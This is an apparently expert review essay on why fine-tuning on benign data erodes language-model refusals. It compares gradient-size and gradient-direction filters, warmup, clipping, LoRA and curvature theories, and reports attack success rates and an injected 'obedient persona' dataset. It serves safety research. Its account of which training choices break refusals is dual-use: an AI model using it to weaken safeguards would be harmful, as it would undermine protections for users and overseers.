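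Most of the safety drift happened in the first 10 training steps. On SAMSum, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in those steps and ended at 25.5% after more than 600. On the database queries, it reached 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues suspect that large updates to the openings of ordinary answers also change the openings of refusals.

They tried two remedies. The first is a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's. The second is warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on these two datasets and on the math problems in GSM8K.

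| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warmup only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Warmup alone prevented most of the drift on the first two datasets and did not lower task scores. The penalty alone worked on the database queries but did almost nothing on SAMSum. Qi and colleagues credit most of the safety improvement to the penalty, which fits their results on deliberately harmful data but not these results on benign data. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT hardly drifted even under ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because its learning rate was a quarter as high.

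Warmup takes little effort, so a developer should try it before filtering out hard examples. Bach and colleagues had much less success limiting updates by clipping gradients, which lowered the ASR on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. The optimizer may explain the difference. Both groups used a version of Adam, whose rescaling largely cancels a uniform reduction in gradient size, whereas warmup reduces the step size directly.

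Another experiment supports the link between shallow alignment and drift. Qi and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training that taught it to refuse even after it had begun a harmful response. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, the ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the extra training. After fine-tuning on the database queries, it was 3.8%, compared with 15.4%.

### Do the shortest answers do the most harm?

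If changes to the opening tokens weaken refusals, very short answers should be especially harmful, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was safest after training on Dolly's shortest answers. They also ranked examples by how far each one's update pointed toward harmful behavior, without correcting for its size. Answers in the top-ranked group averaged 12 tokens, almost the same as in Bach and colleagues' high-gradient group, but the ASR did not fall steadily from the top group to the bottom one. They conclude that short answers get inflated risk scores whatever their effect on safety, and their own method normalizes the updates.

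In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues found instead that training on answers of fewer than four tokens weakened refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The results may differ because the models differ, or because safety classifiers fail to detect that a model has stopped refusing when its replies are very short.

Correcting for length doesn't remove every effect of format. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) also found that raw gradients favored short answers, so its method normalized the gradients. The benign examples it then identified as most damaging to refusals were often lists, bullet points and math problems. The method worked better with gradients from only the first 10 tokens of each answer, which again suggests that the opening is the important part.

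### Different reasons for a high loss

A high loss shows that the model didn't expect an answer, but not why. The table lists five reasons and uses the shop with the 45-day return policy as the example where possible.

| Reason | Example | Sensible treatment | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | "45" instead of "You have 45 days" | Keep it if the developer wants short answers; otherwise rewrite it | Probably the main thing Bach and colleagues' high-gradient set tested |
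| Wrong label | "You have 54 days" | Correct or remove it | No separate test |
| New fact | "You have 45 days" | Keep it | No separate test |
| Difficult reasoning | A correct solution to a hard math problem | Keep it if there is enough data to learn the method | Tests on math data, but not on easy and hard problems separately |
| Conflict with trained behavior | A direct answer to a harmless question that the model refuses | Decide whether the old behavior was a mistake | No separate test on benign data |

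A training example can be hard for reasons unrelated to safety. Post-training teaches a chatbot to be wordy, so a one-word answer conflicts with its trained behavior whatever the subject. Bach and colleagues found that high-gradient examples moved models back toward their pretrained predictions. Some of that movement may have been a loss of chat style, which would not by itself make a model less safe.

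Average loss per token is more likely to miss difficult reasoning than any other kind of difficulty. Most tokens in a long solution are easy to predict, so the solution will probably look easier than a one-word answer, even if the model could not have found the few steps that matter.

### An experiment that would separate difficulty from format

To find out whether difficulty itself weakens refusals, researchers would need to vary difficulty while keeping the format fixed. None of the safety experiments above did this. A simple design would take questions that have both a familiar and an unfamiliar answer and write each answer in two styles.

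| Format | Familiar fact | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual style | "You have 30 days to return it." | "You have 45 days to return it." |
| One word | "30" | "45" |

Researchers would fill each cell with thousands of examples about different subjects, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each cell and repeat the training with several random seeds. Examples within a row should match in question type, answer length and the answer's opening words. Training should use the same warmup for all four cells. The researchers should report how far the parameters moved, since a new fact may require a larger change than a familiar one. The safety test should count lost refusals separately from detailed harmful answers, so that a model doesn't look safe just because its answers have become shorter.

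Reasoning data would need to be matched on step length as well as total length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the length of individual reasoning steps distorts probability-based scores about a hundred times as much as total length does. Two solutions with the same number of tokens could therefore still differ in apparent difficulty because one has shorter steps. Normalizing the gradients would not replace this matching, because it removes differences in their size but not their direction. *DeGMatch* (2026) found that the gradients of longer reasoning examples also align more closely with the average gradient (a correlation of 0.65).

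If refusals weakened only because of the one-word answers, developers could keep the facts and either rewrite the answers in the model's usual style or introduce the new format slowly. If new facts weakened refusals even when written in the usual style, developers would have to accept some drift to teach them, or protect the refusals another way.

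## Gradient size and gradient direction

A gradient norm measures how strongly an example pushes on the parameters, but not in which direction. Two examples with the same norm can have opposite effects on refusals, and one with a small norm can do more damage than one with a large norm. This may be why large gradients predicted safety drift in Bach and colleagues' selection experiment, while a score based on gradient size did not predict it in Wang and colleagues' tests.

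### How one training step changes safety

Let S(θ) be the model's average loss on refusals of harmful requests, so a higher S means that the model is less likely to refuse. Let s be the gradient of S, and let w_i be the weight that training gives to example i. One step of plain gradient descent on that example moves the parameters by −η w_i g_i. Over such a short distance S changes almost in a straight line, so

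S(θ − η w_i g_i) − S(θ) ≈ −η w_i (g_i · s)

The inner product depends on the two lengths and on the angle φ_i between the vectors:

g_i · s = G_i ‖s‖ cos φ_i

The step that fits the example makes refusals more likely when the cosine is positive and less likely when it is negative. In the negative case, the damage is proportional to the norm times the absolute value of the cosine. The table compares two examples, using a learning rate of 0.01, equal weights and a safety gradient of length 1.

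| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 4 | 16 |
| Cosine with the safety gradient | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Norm × cosine | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Rise in safety loss | 0.0060 | 0.0032 |

Example A does almost twice as much harm as example B, though its gradient norm is only a quarter of B's. A filter that removes large gradients would drop B and keep A. B would be more harmful than A only if its cosine were below −0.0375. If its cosine were +0.02, training on B would make the model slightly safer.

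The sampling method can reverse this ranking. Importance sampling with the correction leaves each example's expected contribution unchanged, so A remains worse. If examples are drawn in proportion to their norms without the correction, the expected harm is proportional to 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 for A and 16 × 0.32 = 5.12 for B. Biased sampling can therefore make a hard example the main source of damage even when its gradient is almost at right angles to the safety gradient.

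*GradShield* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) extends the argument from one step to a whole training run. It defines an example's harm as the expected safety score of a model trained without the example minus that of a model trained with it. For a small learning rate η, the paper proves that this difference is η times the average inner product of the example's update and the gradient of the safety score, with an error of order nη² after n steps. The proof inserts the example at a random point in training. The step on that example contributes the main term, and each later step adds an error of order η² because it starts from slightly different parameters. The approximation is therefore most accurate for short runs with small learning rates.

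The theorem allows for optimizers that transform the gradient before each step, and Hu and colleagues name Adam as one. But the proof assumes that each update depends only on the current gradient. Adam's updates also depend on running averages of past gradients, so a training example can affect later steps in ways the proof doesn't account for.

Hu and colleagues score each example once, using the aligned model and a single harmful request. Their safety score is the model's score for "I" as the first word of the response minus its score for "Sure". Scores from one request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others. In one test, they mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that teach the model an obedient persona. The attack success rate (ASR) was 75% after training on the full mix and 1% after training on the filtered data, with no loss in summary quality. Content filters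 missed many of the persona examples, but because the researchers added them deliberately, the test provides little evidence about ordinary benign data.

### A score based on direction

Wang and colleagues measure direction on benign data. They first construct two reference directions in parameter space. To get the danger direction, they fine-tune the aligned model on 3,000 harmful examples and subtract the original parameters. They make one version with the Aegis dataset and another with BeaverTails. To get the safety direction, they train the original model to prefer safer answers to less safe ones and again subtract the original parameters.

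The directions were checked by moving three models along each one without further training. Moving along either danger direction made all three models less safe. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B safer. Llama-2-7B was already so safe that only small moves had a predictable effect.

The score for an example z compares its update with both directions in every weight matrix m to which LoRA applies:

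score(z) = Σ_m [cos(u_m, d_m) − cos(u_m, v_m)]

Here u_m is the change that one gradient step on the example would make to the matrix, d_m is the danger direction and v_m is the safety direction. The score does not depend on the size of the gradient. If the two cosines for a matrix are 0.05 and −0.01, that matrix adds 0.06 to the score whether the gradient norm is 4 or 16.

A first-order approximation also connects direction to loss. For an update u that has not been normalized,

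u · (θ_harmful − θ₀) ≈ η [L(z; θ₀) − L(z; θ_harmful)]

An example points toward danger if the harmful model predicts its answer better than the original model does. The expression in brackets has the same form as the RHO-LOSS score, with the harmful model in place of the helper. A high loss on the original model is not enough, because the harmful model's loss may be just as high. The approximation motivates the score but does not prove that it works, since the harmful model is many training steps away and the actual score normalizes each update.

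### Testing the ranking

Wang and colleagues tested the score with the same five-set design they used for gradient size. The next table gives the ASR on CategoricalHarmfulQA for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, using the BeaverTails danger direction. The first row is the full method, and each of the next four changes one part of it. The last two rows are alternatives: the size-based score from Guan and colleagues, and a reward model that judges the safety of each example's text without gradients.

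| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Safety direction only | 27.1% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Less sensitive starting point | 38.4% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| No normalization | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
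| Gradient size and answer length | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The full score ordered all five sets correctly. Without normalization, the gap between the extreme sets shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points, and the middle set became the most harmful. The danger direction alone found the worst examples nearly as well as the full score but put the fourth set out of order.

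The effect of normalization is surprising because the first-order formula includes gradient size. Wang and colleagues attribute it to short answers, whose large gradients inflate their scores. Two other explanations are plausible. They trained with a version of Adam, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger step. They also calculated the scores once but trained for ten passes. The formula applies to the gradient at each step, which the initial norm may predict badly, since a one-word answer that starts with a very large gradient may be easy after the first pass.

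Across three models, two datasets and both danger directions, the score ranked the sets correctly in 10 of 12 cases on this benchmark and in 9 of 12 on each of two others. The highest-risk set was always more harmful than the lowest-risk one. These results are much stronger than those for gradient size, but they probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model. Wang and colleagues calculate the score at a point where safety is sensitive to small changes, often a checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run. When scores from the most sensitive checkpoint did not predict harm consistently, they sometimes chose another checkpoint. They report doing this in at least three of the 12 cases, though not in the Qwen example above.

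They also report no repeated runs, and one result suggests that single runs can be erratic. On AdvBench, the middle set from Alpaca gave Qwen3-8B an ASR of 76.0%, higher than the 70.0% for the highest-risk set and far above the 17.7% for the second set.

The reward model separated the extreme sets by an average of 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the direction score, although it rarely ordered all five sets correctly. A developer could therefore find some of the risk in these supposedly benign datasets from the text, without calculating gradients.

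Scores from Qwen3-8B also correctly ranked Dolly examples by risk for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. But even the lowest-risk set left Llama with an attack success rate (ASR) of 28.0%, so a low rank does not make an example safe. When Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth, Qwen3-8B's ASR after training on the highest-risk set was 13.9% instead of 71.3%.

For now, the score is better suited to measuring risk than to preparing training data. A developer would need to train a harmful model, a safer one and usually a pilot model before scoring any examples. Wang and colleagues did not test how well their models learned the new task, so it is unknown how much removing the high-risk examples would impair that learning.

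### Filtering a large dataset by direction

Reddy and colleagues used gradient direction to filter training data. They compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 with those of about 43,000 unsafe responses. To save computation, they used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients for its last four blocks and compressed them. This took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses and trained larger models on the rest.

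The table gives average ASRs over three runs for GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to each harmful request.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Most similar fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Filtering by gradient direction helped every model, and refusals of harmless requests changed by less than four points. The random control shows that the benefit did not come just from using less data, although random removal accounted for nearly half of it on the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment did not include a filter based on gradient size, so it doesn't show how much direction adds beyond size alone. Answer length cannot fully explain which examples were removed, since their answers were clearly shorter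 in only 6 of 11 major subsets.

Stricter filtering worked less well. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data, Llama 3.2 1B's ASR rose back to 39.0%. One likely reason is that similarity to unsafe responses partly reflects the subject of a conversation. At the 20% setting, the filter had already removed 39% of the WildJailbreak subset, including some plain refusals of harmful requests.

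Another of their experiments shows that gradient direction depends on the state of the model. They compared insecure code with matched secure code in models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. In Mistral Small 24B, the insecure example's gradient was more similar than the secure example's to the gradients of harmful responses in 86.5% of random pairs. Before that training, the figure was 43.1%, slightly below chance. A direction measured on the aligned model may therefore miss a connection that appears only later. Measuring after the damage doesn't always work either, because Hu and colleagues' filter stopped separating harmful from benign examples when they calculated its scores on a compromised model.

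### Do large gradients point toward the pretrained model?

Bach and colleagues looked for a link between gradient size and gradient direction. They subtracted the aligned model's parameters from those of its pretrained version to get a reversion direction, which points back to the model before alignment. They then compared this direction with the gradients of 500 random Dolly examples.

The cosines over all parameters were only about 0.006, because two vectors with billions of components are usually almost at right angles. Bach and colleagues therefore kept only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most in each part of the model. The table's last column gives the correlation between an example's gradient norm and its cosine.

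| Part of the model | Average cosine, large gradients | Average cosine, moderate gradients | Correlation with norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention values | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, middle layers | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer, feed-forward part | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer, attention values | −0.029 | −0.033 | 0.33 |
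| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layers | −0.020 | −0.024 | 0.03 |

The relationship is weak and appears only in parts of the final layer. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in the cosines, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. The correlation for Llama's last layer as a whole was −0.05. The main table lists the Qwen model as the 7-billion-parameter version used in the safety tests, but the appendix describes the analysis as using a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

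The sign of the cosine is also a problem. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so with the vectors as the paper defines them, a positive cosine means that a training step moves the model away from its pretrained parameters, which is the opposite of reversion. Bach and colleagues may have reversed one of the vectors in their code, but they don't mention this in the paper.

Their measurements of output probabilities are better evidence for reversion. After training on high-gradient examples, Qwen2.5-7B had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one. After training on moderate examples, it was 0.18 from the pretrained model and 0.17 from the aligned one. Llama showed the same pattern. The outputs moved toward pretrained behavior, but this doesn't establish that each large gradient pointed in that direction.

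Even if the sign is right, most of the effect comes from gradient size, according to the direction analysis. The large-gradient group's average cosine for Qwen's attention values was only 1.14 times the moderate group's, while in the separate audit of Dolly, the two groups' average gradient norms differed by a factor of 4.3.

### What the clipping test shows

Bach and colleagues conclude that the erosion of safety depends on which examples the model trains on and not just on the size of their gradients. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by using gradient clipping to limit gradient size. Ordinary fine-tuning, which already clipped gradients to a norm of 1.0, gave an ASR of 36.7%. Lowering the limit to 0.5 gave 31.2%, and lowering it to 0.1 gave 32.4%. Moderate-gradient selection gave 10.2%.

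The test can't support that conclusion, because standard clipping limits the norm of the whole batch's gradient. If the batch gradient has norm B and the limit is c, clipping multiplies the gradient by c/B whenever B is larger than c. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) explains that this scales every example's contribution by the same factor. A hard example that dominated the batch gradient before clipping therefore still dominates it afterwards.

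The table shows this for a batch of three examples, with each one's share of the summed gradient norms.

| Gradient norm | No clipping | Whole batch clipped | Each example clipped at 3.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| 3.89 | 18% | 18% | 43% |
| 16.77 | 76% | 76% | 43% |

The optimizer weakens the test further. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of its square, v. If clipping multiplies every gradient by c, then m becomes cm and √v becomes c√v, so the step m/√v hardly changes. The factors don't fully cancel when only some batches exceed the limit, or when batches exceed it by different amounts. But in practice, clipping can happen at almost every step. According to *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), every language-modeling pipeline uses some form of clipping. In the small language models trained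 for *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), at least 98.7% of the gradient norms after warmup were above the limit.

Bach and colleagues do not report how often their batches exceeded the limit, but their results fit the same pattern, since lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 made almost no difference. Training on a random fifth of each batch gave an ASR of 31.1%, about the same as the best clipping result.

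*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the difference between a gradient's overall size and its composition, using another kind of model. The model was trained on data from three sources with different numerical scales. Adam removed the effect of the large overall gradient, but the high-scale source still dominated training, and the model learned it first.

A sharper test would clip each example's gradient before averaging the batch, a technique that *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) proposes for noisy gradients. This requires a separate gradient for each example, which Bach and colleagues' filter already calculates for most of the batch. Researchers could set the limit at the median norm and compare three runs on the same random fifth of the data: one with per-example clipping, one with ordinary clipping and one with the large-gradient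 examples replaced by moderate ones.

Per-example clipping limits the size of each example's gradient without changing its direction. If clipping lowered the ASR about as much as replacement did, gradient size would be the main problem, but if much of the drift remained, direction would matter more. In the earlier comparison of two examples, clipping at a norm of 4 would reduce B's harm from 0.0032 to 0.0008 and leave A's at 0.0060.

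### When size is a usable stand-in

Gradient size ranks examples correctly when their cosines with the safety gradient are negative and fairly similar. Average norms in Bach and colleagues' audit differed 12-fold, so size would still put the high- and low-gradient groups in the right order unless the low-gradient examples had cosines more than 12 times as negative. The cosines are most likely to meet this condition when the examples share a format and are hard for the same reason. That could explain why size worked in the selection experiment, where many of the hardest examples were short answers.

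Gradient size is a poor guide to which examples erode safety when a dataset mixes very short and very long answers, or when some examples strengthen refusals. A refusal that the model is unlikely to produce has a large gradient, but training on it should make the model safer. Gradient size is also less reliable for long training runs if it is measured only once, at the start.

A developer who already has the gradients can check whether size alone is good enough for filtering. This involves calculating the safety gradient from a small set of refusals, then ranking a few hundred training examples by gradient norm and again by norm times cosine with the safety gradient. If the rankings agree, filtering by norm is reasonable. Otherwise, the ranking that includes the cosine is the better guide to the first steps of training.

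The gradient's direction early in training may not be a good guide to its direction later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into safety-sensitive directions even when the first steps avoid them. In one experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), avoiding examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, so more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

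## Why safety can erode without hard examples

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when a developer leaves out the training examples that look most dangerous. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 benign examples that seemed to conflict least with safety, and the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The training settings were harsh, but other experiments suggest that the choice of examples matters more when fine-tuning is gentler.

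### Training on low-conflict examples

Guo and colleagues made two safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. The original model answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and the safer versions answered none. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of each model for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples.

They chose the low-conflict examples in two ways. The first, from He and colleagues, ranks examples by comparing the direction of each one's gradient with that of openly harmful examples. The second, from Guan and colleagues, scores examples by gradient size and answer length. This score doesn't measure conflict directly, but it is a useful test here because low-scoring examples tend to have small gradients. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning.

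| Model | Lowest by direction | Lowest by size and length | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained on 256 safety examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| Trained on 10,000 safety examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Selection helped in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 28.8 points, but never enough to make a model safe. In the sixth, the model trained on 10,000 safety examples did 7.2 points worse with low-scoring data than with random data. That gap may be noise, since the paper's two sets of results for random examples differ by up to 3.8 points. The paper's summary doesn't mention this exception and describes the second ranking as following the same overall trend.

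The introduction goes too far in the other direction when it calls the damage from low-conflict and random examples comparable, since a drop from 83.0% to 54.2% is substantial. The results support the paper's more careful conclusion that conflict affects how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose most of its safety without conflict.

### Are refusals erased or bypassed?

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns this recognition into a refusal. Their first evidence comes from the Fisher information. For each weight matrix, they computed

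F = (1/N) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of refusal *i*, and N is 100. The largest eigenvalue of F measures sensitivity in the direction where a small parameter change affects refusals most. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the total sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science answers.

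These measurements also have simpler explanations. Refusals are worded much more alike than science answers, which would make their gradients more alike. Gradients on refusals also grow whenever refusals become less likely, so the 11.2-fold increase could be a result of the lost safety rather than its cause. The location of the increase is more informative, because sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones.

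The second kind of evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy a model's internal state at one layer into another model processing the same prompt. Guo and colleagues copied states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the first token of the response, then measured how far the highest-scoring refusal word led the highest-scoring compliance word. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's lead.

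That figure is unsurprising because the model only rescales its state after the last layer and converts it into token scores, so copying that state should restore nearly everything. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative. It suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers override a signal that is still present. Readings from the intermediate layers fit this account. Scores for refusal words still rose through the fine-tuned network, but scores for compliance words rose more.

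Retraining on a few safety examples also restored refusals. Ten examples returned the attack success rate to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples. The researchers did not test whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, so some of this recovery may come from models refusing indiscriminately.

Making responses begin with "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. This is weaker evidence that safety training survived, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from base models without safety training.

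Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) offer separate support in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They compared three models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.99 for harmful content and between −0.47 and 0.86 for other kinds of data, so fine-tuning preserved the pattern of losses on harmful content. But a correlation doesn't measure the overall level of loss, and it would be 1 even if every harmful answer had become more likely by the same factor.

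### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Guo and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on random Alpaca examples. The table includes scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and method | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
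| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.6 points, and 5,000 examples brought it close to chance. The paper describes the general damage from 100 examples as mild, but a developer who saw these scores would probably reject the model before testing its refusals. The results are therefore better evidence about fine-tuning that damages a model's general abilities than about competent fine-tuning that happens to damage safety.

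LoRA prevented nearly all the drift at 100 examples. At 5,000, it still protected Qwen well but left Llama with an ASR of 44.8%. The safer version of Llama trained on 256 examples had already reached an ASR of 24.5% after 100 benign examples, so LoRA does not guarantee safety even on a small dataset.

Part of LoRA's advantage may come from learning less of the new task. With 100 examples, five passes and batches of 32, LoRA made at most 20 updates. It also normally starts with one of its two added matrices set to zero, which slows the first few updates. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the models learned to follow Alpaca's instructions under either method. They would need to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same score on the new task to tell how much of the advantage comes from slower learning.

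### Learning rate and batch size

The full fine-tuning runs on 100 examples used only 25 updates, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Those settings are close to the most harmful ones Guan and colleagues found. In their tests, harmfulness peaked with 50 to 100 training examples and with batch sizes between 10 and 20. It also rose and then leveled off as the learning rate increased above 5 × 10⁻⁵. They had selected damaging examples, so the peaks could be elsewhere for random data.

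In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor optimization choices often cause the safety loss that others consider unavoidable in fine-tuning. They reduced the rate of unsafe responses from an initial 16% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. Similarly, Wang and colleagues greatly reduced drift with a lower learning rate, and Qi and colleagues did so with warmup.

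A lower learning rate is therefore a sensible first remedy, and it does not require scoring examples. But it can also keep the model from fully learning the new task, so a developer should lower the rate only as far as the task score remains acceptable.

### Safety basins and sudden collapse

The safety basins that Peng and colleagues found have sharp edges, which helps explain how ordinary updates can add up to a safety failure. General ability, by contrast, peaks at the trained parameters and declines gradually in every direction. A model near the edge of its basin can therefore do well on both refusal and ability tests, even though a little more training would break its refusals.

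Bach and colleagues use this picture to argue against hard examples, since one large step might cross the boundary while many small steps might stay inside. Whether small steps stay inside depends on their directions. If n steps of length ℓ point in unrelated directions, they move the model a distance of about ℓ√n, but if they all point the same way, they move it nℓ. For 1,000 steps of length 0.01, these distances are about 0.32 and 10. Benign examples often share a format and a tone, so their gradients can point in a similar direction even when each one is small. A uniform set of easy examples could therefore move a model further than a varied set of hard ones.

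Wang and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and, at each step t, measured how far the model had moved along their danger direction:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · v

where v is the danger direction scaled to length 1. In the first phase, p rose from 0 to 6 while the safety score, an automated rating of the model's responses, slipped only from about 5 to 4. In the second phase, the movement slowed down but the score fell from 4 to below 1. Llama-2-7B showed the same two phases on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B showed them on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca, so sudden collapse is common without being universal.

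The amount of data also mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen on 3,000 Alpaca examples, the distance p reached about 8 and the safety score ended at 3.8. With 50,000 examples, p reached about 12 and the score fell to −0.3, leaving none of the earlier safety.

A sharp boundary in parameter space may not be the only reason for the sudden drop, because the researchers had each model always choose its most likely next token. If the only two possible openings were a refusal and a compliant answer, a model that gave the refusal a probability of 0.51 would always refuse, and one that gave it 0.49 would never refuse. A gradual change in probability can therefore look like a collapse. Developers can get an earlier warning by tracking the probability of refusal during training as well as the ASR.

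### How curvature can bend a safe update

Even a gradient that initially avoids every safety-sensitive direction may not keep avoiding them. Springer, Lee and colleagues develop this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026). Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned model, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. With very small steps, plain gradient descent follows a smooth path, and after a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) the parameters have moved by

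θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is the initial direction of the path. The second is the bend in the path, which can point into safety-sensitive directions even if g does not. Movement into those directions then grows as t². Near a well-aligned model, the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this happens. Suppose the new task's loss is −a + ab, the safety loss is 50b², and both parameters start at zero. The first step changes only a, so the safety loss stays at zero. Once a is positive, lowering b also reduces the task loss, so b drifts to about −t²/2 after training time t and the safety loss rises.

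| Time t | b | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. A filter that scored the training data only once, at the start, would flag none of it.

The fourth-power law applies under three conditions, which the paper calls the alignment instability condition. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions, the first gradient must barely overlap with them, and the curvature must push the training path into them. If the first gradient already overlaps with these directions substantially, damage starts immediately and grows as t², which is faster at first. The fourth-power law describes a slow start followed by rapid decline, similar to the two phases Wang and colleagues saw.

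Springer and colleagues do not fully prove the law. Their proof approximates the safety loss by a quadratic, which leaves an error that can grow as t³. When t is small, this error can be larger than the predicted t⁴ loss and could cancel it. The example above avoids the problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The theory also assumes smooth gradient descent, whereas developers usually train with larger steps and Adam. The main version assumes that the starting model's safety behavior is already optimal, though an appendix relaxes this.

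Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In two small models, safety did depend mostly on a few directions. After full fine-tuning, parameter changes from harmful datasets generally overlapped more with those directions than changes from benign datasets did, but the pattern was unclear with LoRA. The researchers did not measure how the damage grew over time, or the strength of the curvature effect, which they say requires too much computation to measure. Their description of safety loss as "structurally inevitable" is therefore too strong for fine-tuning in general. Still, the argument gives a good reason to recalculate risk scores during training.

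### Do models return to their pretrained behavior?

Bach and colleagues explain drift by elasticity, a theory that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. It treats a model as if each dataset it has learned from pulled on it like a spring. For a dataset D and a model with output distribution p_θ, the pull is proportional to

|D| × ΔKL(p_θ ‖ p_D)

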